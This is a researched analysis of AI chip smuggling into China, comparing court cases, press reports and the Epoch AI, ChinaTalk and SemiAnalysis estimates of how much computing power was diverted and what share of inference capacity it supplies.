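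The order of 27 servers for $7.6 million comes from this case. If the other servers cost about the same and held eight chips each, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips. Given the dates, the chips were probably H100s or older models, which would amount to 8,500 H100e or less.

Another charge, reported in November 2026, involves 917 servers, or about 7,300 chips if each server holds eight. This charge and the Lui case would together raise the tally by about 16,000 chips, or a tenth, if none of those chips are already counted under another name.

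Failed smuggling attempts are evidence of demand and of smuggling methods, but they don't add to the total because they put no chips in China. A week after the Supermicro charges in March, prosecutors indicted three other people over Supermicro servers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes the allegation as an attempt to ship servers to China.

### Sellers and records inside China

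The rest of the tally comes from five sellers whom reporters found at the Chinese end of the trade. They described or documented specific deals, and Epoch AI attributes about 9,300 chips to them in total. The largest seller, a broker called Mike, accounts for 4,800 chips. The two smallest are a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 A100s and a college student with six.

These accounts are hard to check, since the sellers mostly used partial or assumed names and may have wanted to seem important. One account does include a detail that could in principle be confirmed, an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia inspected the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts the order as 2,400 chips. If the account is accurate, the chips ended up on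 the gray market despite the inspection.

C4ADS has looked for chips in Chinese procurement and trade records. Its counts are small compared with those in the prosecutions, which is almost unavoidable because they include only chips that are explicitly mentioned. A purchase listed simply as "servers" would not be counted. The records are still valuable because they don't depend on American prosecutors or on brokers who talk to reporters, and a procurement record can point to a buyer inside China. Most of the prosecutions identify the people who shipped the chips but provide little information about who received them.

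### Epoch AI's tally

The table shows Epoch AI's numbers with the legal status of each case. The sums of the entries differ slightly from Epoch AI's totals because of rounding.

| Case | Status | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Charged; one defendant has pleaded guilty | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | Reported; company denies it and faces no charges | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | Charged in Singapore; chief executive pleaded not guilty | 10,000 | 10,000 |
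| Li Ming | Charged in Singapore | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Hao Global | Pleaded guilty | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | Charged | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | Charged | 400 | 126 |
| Five sellers in China | Reported | 9,300 | 9,200 |
| **Epoch AI's total** | | **157,000** | **282,000** |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up 89% of the computing power and 83% of the chips. Their share of the computing power is higher because Epoch AI thinks both involved many B200s, while the other cases mostly involved H100s.

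Epoch AI cites a plea deal as evidence that the chips arrived only for the Hao Global entry, which accounts for less than 1% of the computing power. About 56% comes from cases in which prosecutors have brought charges but no defendant has admitted the quantity. The remaining 43% is based on press reports, nearly all of it on the Megaspeed audit.

So the tally isn't a minimum for how much smuggling has taken place. Counting only the Hao Global plea and the $510 million of servers that prosecutors allege went to China gives about 18,000 chips, or 31,000 H100e. But it seems unlikely that Company-1 sent on only three weeks' worth of servers and kept the rest in a country with little room for them. The tally isn't a maximum either, because it leaves out undiscovered schemes.

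### Whether the two largest cases overlap

Supermicro's chips should be added to Megaspeed's only if they are different chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought they were, partly because Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies. The other reason was that press reports suggested Megaspeed got its hardware directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, another server maker, so there was no obvious way for its imports to include Supermicro's servers.

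The December indictment weakens the second reason. If prosecutors are right, Liaw and Shao were obtaining Supermicro servers for Megaspeed through other buyers. If Company-1 bought a server and passed it to Megaspeed, which imported it and then sent it to China, that server would be included in the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro entry. Its chips would also be among those that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, so Epoch AI would have counted them twice.

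It isn't clear that many servers took this path. The order for more than 1,000 servers allegedly went through a Japanese company, whereas the $2.5 billion consists of sales to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. If the order is separate from those sales, it is missing from the Supermicro entry, and adding it would raise the tally. Company-1 could also have sent servers straight to Megaspeed's customers in China. Those servers would not appear in Megaspeed's import figures, so the tally would count them only once.

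But the overlap could also be much larger than one order. When it announced the charges, the Department of Justice described a "multibillion-dollar conspiracy" to buy servers for Megaspeed and other customers in China. A thousand servers would cost only about $280 million at the price in the Lui case. Megaspeed's share of the rest is not public.

Excluding Megaspeed from the tally removes any chance of counting its chips twice. This leaves about 107,000 chips, or 171,000 H100e, which is 39% less computing power. Supermicro then accounts for 82% of what remains, so the total depends even more on the outcome of Liaw's trial.

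The lower total is also right if Nvidia located the Megaspeed chips, as it says it did. Otherwise, it probably subtracts too much. If the overlap were 8,000 chips, the size of the order through Japan, the tally would fall only to about 149,000 chips. Even if all 8,000 were B200s, the tally would fall by no more than 20,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling would fall by less than 39% without Megaspeed, because its model already discounts the case. Megaspeed supplies a little under 30% of the computing power in the known cases if each of the two big cases is counted at the midpoint of the model's range and the other entries are taken at face value. The estimate also uses separate evidence about sales inside China, which removing Megaspeed would not change.

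The indictment also gives some official support to the suspicion that Megaspeed's business involved shipments to China, which would raise the estimate. Modeling the number of diverted Megaspeed chips as anywhere from zero to 50,000 was reasonable in April, but the lowest numbers in that range now look less likely. An updated estimate would have to account for both this and the possible overlap, and it might not be far from the old one.

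Epoch AI flagged another possible overlap, involving the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times reported as smuggled during about three months of 2025. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Some of these were probably in the $510 million of Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China during three weeks of the same period, because the newspaper's report repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products. Epoch AI uses the $1 billion only as evidence of resale, so the overlap does not inflate its tally of 157,000.

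### The report of 240,000 chips

The Information reported that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, a number larger than the whole tally. It said Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments through these companies. The report relied on two people who know her, and prosecutors have not charged her.

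The dollar total divided by the number of chips is about $31,000 per chip, almost exactly the price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro entry. This match is weak support for the number of chips, because someone may have calculated that number by dividing the dollar total by a typical price. There is no public list of shipments or buyers to check it against, and moving that many chips would take a very large operation.

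The report's 240,000 chips are also hard to add to the other cases. Grunewald notes that it is unclear how many of them overlap with Megaspeed's purchases, and after the December indictment, some may also overlap with the Supermicro case. If none of them were in Epoch AI's tally, the documented total would rise to about 397,000. If they included all of the Megaspeed and Supermicro chips, it would be about 267,000. Either total is more than half of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved to China in 2024 and 2025, though some of the shipments in the report may fall outside those years.

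## How many smuggled chips were never detected

Prosecutors and reporters have probably found only a minority of the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Publicly known cases account for about 150,000 of these, after a discount for false allegations and for chips that went elsewhere. The other roughly 500,000, about three-quarters of the total, have never appeared in a prosecution or a news report. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability to a range of totals that would leave between about 140,000 and more than 1.4 million H100e undetected.

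Nobody can count undetected smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from what they can observe. Some multiply the number of sellers in China by how many chips each one sells. Others divide the number of chips in known cases by the share of smuggling they think is detected. In both methods, at least one input is mostly a judgment.

### Sellers multiplied by sales

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, June 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,000 to 770,000. Most later estimates build on this one. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had thought a concerted effort would have an even chance of bringing in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They raised their estimate more than tenfold because reporters had since found a working market for smuggled chips.

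Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found about 70 distributors in China advertising banned chips online and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, about half to double that number, because some of the 70 might have had nothing to sell or run several storefronts, while the biggest dealers might not advertise at all. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, but they also described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, so the model uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month.

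The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller a year. Multiplying them gives about 120,000 chips, close to the published median. The full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input thousands of times and records the spread of the results. The number of sellers varies by a factor of four and sales per seller by a factor of nearly 60, so sales per seller account for most of the uncertainty. If the 75 sellers had sold 200 chips each, the total would have been 15,000.

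The model also includes a second route, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Between one and ten of them each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send 40% to 99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist assigned a 20% chance to this route operating alongside the smaller sellers in 2024, and another 5% to the possibility that their whole framework was wrong. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, which make up most of the documented total, look much more like this second route than like a network of small dealers. But the only Supermicro shipments to China that prosecutors have both dated and priced took place in 2025, so the resemblance doesn't prove the 2024 odds wrong.

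As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. These averages imply a stock of about 100,000 H100s across all the listings in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and two dealers may advertise the same chips. But a buyer of several thousand chips would probably negotiate privately with a supplier, and that sale would never appear on a public website.

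In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen described interviews by The Information in mid-2024 with participants in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence that it had completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the price implied by the broker William's $120 million order, eight networks with $100 million in deals each would have moved 16,000 chips, which is a rough minimum. The median estimate for 2024 is almost nine times higher, so most of it is extrapolation.

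Grunewald and Fist also warn that their approach probably understates how hard smuggling is, because it models the ways a large operation could succeed but not the ways it could fail. The estimate for the routes they modeled may therefore be too high. They treat the result as a guide to how much attention the problem deserves until better data is available.

### Known cases divided by a detection rate

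Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, after the first Supermicro indictment, and so had much larger cases to work with. Its diversion model starts from those cases. A simplified version is:

total smuggled = documented chips × share that arrived × reporting accuracy ÷ detection rate

The documented chips total 282,000 H100e. Counting Supermicro and Megaspeed at the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for how many of their chips reached China reduces this to about 190,000 H100e, or two-thirds. To account for false or exaggerated allegations, we then multiply by reporting accuracy, which has a median of 80%, leaving about 152,000 H100e.

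The remaining step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Never detected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 460,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's median detection rate is about 25%. Lowering it to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e to the estimate, while raising it to 80% removes about 420,000. This is one reason the published range extends much further above the median than below it. The simplified calculation gives a total about 15% higher than the full diversion model's median of 530,000 H100e (with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million), probably because the full model discounts the individual cases a little more heavily.

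Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in its main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. The footnote probably describes the model that produced the results, because it gives a median of 24.5%, which matches a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with a range of 10% to 60%. A range of 10% to 80% would imply a median of 28%. The discrepancy matters mainly for the low end of the chip estimate, which is about 250,000 H100e if the maximum detection rate is 60% and about 190,000 if it is 80%.

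### Why the detection rate is hard to pin down

Epoch AI based the 25% figure on an analogy with tax evasion, which has a detection rate of 25%, and corporate fraud, which has a rate of 33%. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching someone who has falsified business records can expose years of earlier transactions, while seizing a package of drugs reveals much less about earlier shipments.

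The true detection rate may be lower. Tax authorities audit returns routinely, while BIS, the US export control office, had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. BIS is also limited in what it can investigate inside China. Cases also take a long time to become public. The California dealer arrested in October 2026 allegedly shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024, so many of the 2025 shipments may not be public yet.

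But there are also reasons to think the share of smuggled chips that were detected is higher. Large orders have to go through a small number of server makers, which keep sales records, and reporters have been investigating chip smuggling since 2023. The known cases vary widely in size. If big schemes are easier to catch than small ones, investigators could have found most of the chips even if they missed most of the smugglers.

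At a 25% rate, the 460,000 undetected H100e would equal about four more schemes the size of the Supermicro case (using its discounted size), or about 260 the size of Hao Global, the Texas company whose owner pleaded guilty. Four more schemes as large as Supermicro seem possible, given how long that one lasted. Hundreds of smaller ones are also possible in a market where dozens of dealers advertise openly, though each scheme would need a supply of servers.

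New cases do not automatically raise the estimated total. The two prosecutions that surfaced in October and November 2026 involve about 16,000 chips, but the estimate already includes hundreds of thousands of undetected chips, and these are probably some of them. They therefore raise the share detected, and adding them to the documented chips and dividing by 25% again would overstate the total.

The Information reported that 240,000 chips reached China through one group of companies. If the report is accurate and those chips are separate from the known cases, they would account for well over half of the chips that Epoch AI treats as undetected. In that case, either about 70% of all smuggling would now have been discovered, or the April estimate was too low. If the 240,000 mostly overlap with the Supermicro and Megaspeed chips, the report suggests that Epoch AI discounted those two cases too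 much.

### The gray market during the H20 ban

Epoch AI's second model starts with evidence from the Chinese side of the trade. Its best evidence for 2025 is a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of smuggled chips in roughly the three months after the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025.

The trade was fairly open. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a republished version of the investigation, describes sellers advertising H100s and H200s on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two of China's main social media apps. Hundreds of traders and data center suppliers used online groups to match buyers with stock. Photos and videos showed packaging with the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus, though the newspaper did not suggest that these companies knew about the sales. One distributor, who compared the trade to a seafood market, said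 there was no shortage.

The $1 billion comes to about 44,000 H100e if 55% of the chips were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes. If that pace had lasted all year, the total would have been about 176,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000, which implies that the newspaper's reporters found only about a third of the trade. That share seems reasonable for reporters working from the outside, but it means the estimate assumes a lot of trade that they did not find.

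Like Grunewald and Fist, the resale model multiplies the number of sellers by annual sales per seller. For 2024, it uses their ranges for both, including 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it widens the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer news reports gave a count. It also allows for much larger sales per seller during the H20 ban, up to about 40,000 chips a year. That limit is based on Gate of the Era, a reseller that reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those three months. At the price implied by the $1 billion conversion, this is about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 a year.

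Epoch AI then scales up its estimate to include chips that never pass through a dealer. Some companies import chips themselves through a shell company, and reporters are unlikely to hear of these imports because nobody has to advertise. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers that reporters could find, with a range of 57% to 96%, so the adjustment adds about a fifth to the estimate. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The top of that interval is very high because the model multiplies an uncertain number of sellers by even more uncertain sales.

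### Combining the two models

Both models estimate the same quantity, so Epoch AI averages random draws from them. It gives more weight to the diversion model because the indictments provide specific amounts. The published result is a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, even though the diversion model has more weight. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging their draws raises the median, as Epoch AI notes. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one model often offsets a low draw from the other.

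Averaging draws from independent lognormal distributions that match the two published intervals, with weights of 60% and 40%, reproduces the combined figures almost exactly. If instead one of the models is right and nobody knows which, choosing the diversion model 60% of the time and the resale model 40% of the time gives a median of about 590,000 H100e and a 90% interval of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider interval probably describes what is known better, because averaging is justified only if the models' errors are unrelated. Both models could be wrong for the same reason, for example if reporters have overestimated the whole trade.

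### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk estimated a lower total of 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. This total adds a new simulation for 2025 to the existing figure for 2024. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, but it accounts for the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

| Median estimate | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses about 140,000 | 169,000 |
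| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for single years don't add up exactly to the median for both years in a simulation, and the conversions of the first column to H100e are Epoch AI's.)

The estimates differ more on which chips were smuggled than on how many. Over the two years, Epoch AI estimates about 23% more chips than the other two estimates combined, but 47% more computing power. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The evidence fits Epoch AI's assumption better. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most popular and most available model, the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April 2025, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips appear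 to be from the same generation.

ChinaTalk also made two simplifications. It counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, although Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much weaker. Correcting this would lower its total by about 37,000 H100e. It also calculated its overall range by adding the two years' low ends and adding their high ends. This makes the range too wide, unless the errors in the two years are always equally extreme and in the same direction.

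The Supermicro case alone increased ChinaTalk's simulated estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because it raised the minimum amount that smugglers must have moved.

### Why agreement between the estimates is weak evidence

The three medians are fairly close, but much of that closeness comes from shared inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist. Epoch AI also took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from them, so half of its estimate for that year is close to a rerun of theirs. All three estimates depend on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) shows that Grunewald was already modeling the subject a year earlier. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for feedback, which is good practice but makes the results less independent.

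The estimates for 2025 have more independent support. Epoch AI's diversion model relies mainly on an indictment and an audit, neither of which was available to Grunewald and Fist. The five Chinese sellers who appear in both of Epoch AI's models account for only about 3% of the documented computing power. But ChinaTalk also used the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report, so even the 2025 estimates are different interpretations of much the same evidence.

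Some apparent confirmations just repeat an earlier number. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which closely matches Epoch AI's 466,000. Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's AI chips has included its smuggling estimate since April 30, 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026), so that data can't independently confirm the estimate.

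Estimates of China's total computing power are more independent but too imprecise to help much. A colleague of Zakaria's estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run its models, nearly the same as ChinaTalk's count of supply. Smuggled chips are only about 16% of that count, so removing or doubling them would leave the total well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. This fits a smuggled share of 3%, but also one of 2% or 4%.

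### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs statistics provide a better test because they don't depend on reporters, prosecutors or a guess at the detection rate. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

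Smuggling would produce this kind of gap. An exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide a shipment of restricted servers, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips in 2025. The importer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because China does not enforce the American controls.

The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 103,000 chips at the price in Epoch AI's Supermicro entry, or about 77,000 at the price it uses for the Financial Times report. With Epoch AI's average mix of chips, that is 110,000 to 150,000 H100e, so the gap could account for about a fifth of its median estimate. If the rest exists, it is worth roughly $11 billion to $16 billion at the same prices and must have gone by other routes or under other customs labels.

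Lawful trade could explain part of the gap. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no license. China also records imports by where they were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Hong Kong could appear as Malaysian in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Prices would help separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but the sharp rise in average prices that Nanos and colleagues found came in 2026, so their price evidence is weaker for the two years Juniewicz studied.

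The gap can also miss smuggled chips, since China counts a Taiwanese server that comes through Malaysia as Taiwanese. Smugglers also use false labels. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that servers Malaysia stopped in October 2026, while in transit between two Asian countries, had been declared as electric components. At typical server prices, the $12.2 million shipment held 350 to 400 chips. If a smuggler uses the same false description at both ends of the trip, the servers never enter either country's server statistics.

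The supply of servers in Malaysia was large enough to account for the whole two-year gap. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to trade data reported by Tom's Hardware. At that rate, less than two months of exports would equal the gap. But Malaysia was also building real data centers, so most of these servers may well have stayed there.

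This evidence makes a very small smuggling total less likely, but it barely tests whether the median estimate is right. The chips behind the gap may also include some that were detected. Megaspeed's missing chips, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, were supposed to be in Malaysian data centers. If they went to China, they alone could explain half of the gap.

### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

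SemiAnalysis gives the highest public figure, at least 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) had already given this figure on November 12, three weeks before *No Red Flags*. It excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20. SemiAnalysis has not published the chip mix, said when its count starts, or specified whether the power is for the chips alone or for everything around them as well.

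The conversion to H100e depends heavily on those details. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts and a B200 about 1 kilowatt. A full server, which also has ordinary processors and fans, draws up to about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 or 1.8 per B200. Cooling and networking for a data center might add another 30%. The table assumes equal numbers of H100-class chips and B200s, for an average of 1.7 H100e per chip.

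| What the 1.5 gigawatts covers | Kilowatts per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 0.85 | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |
| Whole servers | 1.5 | 980,000 | 1.7 million |
| Whole data centers | 2.0 | 750,000 | 1.3 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the power figure to "up to 1.5 million" chips, which implies 1 kilowatt each. That is about right for B200s alone but too low if the figure includes servers. If the figure covers only the chips, they would total 3 million H100e, which is implausible because it exceeds ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China in early 2026, including rented chips. The other two readings are more believable. The total also depends on the chip mix. For whole servers, it would be about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and H200s, and about 2 million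 if all were B200s.

Even 1.3 million to 1.7 million H100e is at least twice Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues found $11 billion of suspicious server imports for 2026, or about $9 billion after allowing for licensed H200s. At $400,000 per server, that would buy about 180,000 chips, or 430,000 H100e if all were B200s. Subtracting these leaves about 0.9 million to 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is well above Epoch AI's median but inside its 90% interval.

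The remaining difference could be partly due to how "restricted" is defined. The term might include A100s that Chinese companies bought lawfully before October 2022. ChinaTalk estimates there were about 198,000 of these, and their servers would draw about 0.16 gigawatts. The H200s licensed in 2026 would draw another 0.05 gigawatts. Together, these legal chips could account for about a seventh of the 1.5 gigawatts.

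SemiAnalysis's method is the most independent one described here, since it uses neither Chinese dealers nor court cases. The firm tracks how many chips leave the factories and where they go, and it has consistently counted more chips shipped than it can locate in data centers outside China. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the largest source of chips re-exported to China is the United States itself, which would explain why the Malaysian gap covers so little of the total. But only paying subscribers can see the detailed data, so outsiders can't check it.

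A count based on missing chips is also the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to errors in either. Chips in warehouses or unreported data centers can look as if they went to China. Epoch AI had a similar problem in its chip ownership data. In April 2026 it found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from a residual category, which inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. That error was larger than its median estimate of all the chips ever smuggled to China. SemiAnalysis's figure is a reason to lean toward the upper half of Epoch AI's range, but a fairly weak one unless SemiAnalysis publishes the dates and chip mix behind it.

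## What share of inference capacity the smuggled chips could supply

At the end of 2025, smuggled chips probably made up about 2% of the world's inference capacity, compared with 3% of its computing power. In China, they probably made up between a fifth and a third of inference capacity, compared with about a third of computing power. The inference shares are lower because the totals include the H20s that China bought lawfully and the newest systems in American data centers. Both do more inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, and few smuggled chips are of either kind.

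The 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate could run between 300,000 and 6.5 million AI agents at once. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug, and uses tools like a code editor. The range is wide mostly because the number of agents depends on which model is used.

### Shares of the world's chips, China's and one company's

The table compares the low, median and high estimates of the smuggled stock with four totals for about the end of 2025.

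| Compared with | Total (H100e) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the world | 20 million | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Chips inside China | 1.36 million plus smuggled | 18% | 33% | 54% |
| Chips inside China or rented abroad | 2.39 million plus smuggled | 11% | 22% | 40% |
| Google's own AI chips | almost 4 million | 7% | 17% | 40% |

The world total counts the chips that the leading designers sold from 2022 through 2025, including any that have since failed. Epoch AI's rounded share of 3% implies a slightly larger total of 22 million, which would put the high estimate at 7%.

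The smuggled share of China's total rises more slowly than the number of smuggled chips because those chips also add to the total. ChinaTalk puts the rest of the total at 1.36 million H100e, with 460,000 from lawful purchases and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.1 million to 1.2 million from these two sources, which would raise each estimate of the smuggled share by two to five percentage points.

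The figure for Chinese-made chips could contain a more important error. More than three-quarters of it comes from two Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, which ChinaTalk converted using their advertised speeds, though it calls their real performance an open question. If Chinese chips delivered only half their advertised performance, the median share for smuggled chips would rise from 33% to 42%.

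An official Chinese figure suggests there are fewer smuggled chips. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's estimate cites a speech on a government website that puts China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). Chinese officials usually count 16-bit operations, and an H100 does about one petaflop of those, so the total would be about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting the lawful and Chinese-made chips leaves about 240,000 H100e for smuggled ones, slightly below Epoch AI's low estimate. But officials may be unaware of many gray-market chips, and ChinaTalk's figure for domestic production could be wrong by a few hundred thousand H100e.

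xAI, the leading lab that Epoch AI compares with the smuggled stock, had much less computing power than the biggest companies, so the comparison makes the stock look large. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. That is an average of 2.8 million H100e each, more than four times the median estimate of the smuggled stock. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, came to almost 4 million. The smuggled stock is closer in size to a single very large data center. The one Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

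OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, so ownership data doesn't show how much they have. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate from the first half of 2026 that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. If so, the smuggled chips would provide a fifth to a third as much computing power as OpenAI has, depending on whether China's total includes the chips it rents abroad.

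Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the median estimate of the smuggled stock is equivalent to 264,000 B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* lists rental prices of $2.07 to $2.60 per B200 per hour outside the largest cloud companies. Renting 264,000 of them for three months would cost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, or about an eighth to a seventh of what Anthropic spent. Anthropic probably pays less than these prices, since it buys in bulk and uses many Google and Amazon chips, so the smuggled stock may be an even smaller fraction of its computing power.

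### Why the share of inference is lower

H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, as Epoch AI notes. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 30% of the inference capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 6%. For training capacity, they estimated between 1% and 40%, with a median of 10%.

The smuggled chips' share of capacity is smaller for inference than for training, mostly because of the H20. Grunewald and Fist compared smuggled chips with Huawei's Ascend chips and legally exported H20s. H20s add little training capacity, but their fast memory makes them much more useful for inference. If smuggled chips supply 10% of training capacity, the other two sources together supply nine times as much. If smuggled chips supply 6% of inference capacity, the other two supply almost 16 times as much, so the ratio is about 1.7 times as high for inference.

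Inference aside, the 6% is also much lower than Epoch AI's one-third because it covers one year in which smugglers brought in mostly H100s and older chips while Nvidia was selling H20s freely. In 2025 the smugglers switched to B200s, and in April the US government stopped the H20 sales. Grunewald and Fist expected the smuggled share to be much larger from then on.

A rough version of the same adjustment for the stock at the end of 2025 would count China's H20s by memory bandwidth, as about 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000, and raise the lawful and domestic total from 1.36 million to 2.9 million. The smuggled chips need little correction and would then make up 18% of China's capacity at the median, 9% at the low estimate and 35% at the high one. Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth both limit a busy service, so the median share for inference is probably between 18% and 33%.

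Worldwide, how chips are connected matters more than the H20. Nvidia sells many of its newest chips in racks of 72, called GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72, while smugglers prefer servers with eight chips. The GB300 and B200 have similar arithmetic speeds. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 rack running Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), processes 4.7 times as many tokens per chip as B200 servers when each user gets 72 tokens per second.

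The racks do so well because the largest models are made up of many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In an eight-chip server, every chip has to hold many experts and keep reading them from memory. A rack spreads the experts over more chips, so each chip holds just a few and can read an expert once and apply it to tokens from many users. The rack's fast connections carry the results to the other chips.

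Epoch AI counted 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips worldwide at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* shows a GB200 doing 15% more inference than a B200. If a GB300 does 4.7 times as much as a B200, and all other chips do inference in proportion to their arithmetic, the world had the inference capacity of about 14 million B200s. The smuggled stock would then have made up 1.9% of that capacity at the median, with a range of 0.8% to 4.6%.

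This 2% estimate applies to models as large as Kimi K3. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that ordinary B200 and B300 servers do more work per dollar than the racks on MiniMax M3, which is less than a sixth the size of Kimi K3. For work that a model like MiniMax M3 can do, 3% remains a reasonable estimate of the smuggled share.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that includes memory and the connections between chips. At these rates, a stock of smuggled chips that stopped growing would lose its share of inference capacity almost twice as fast as its share of H100e.

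### Smuggled and rented chips compared

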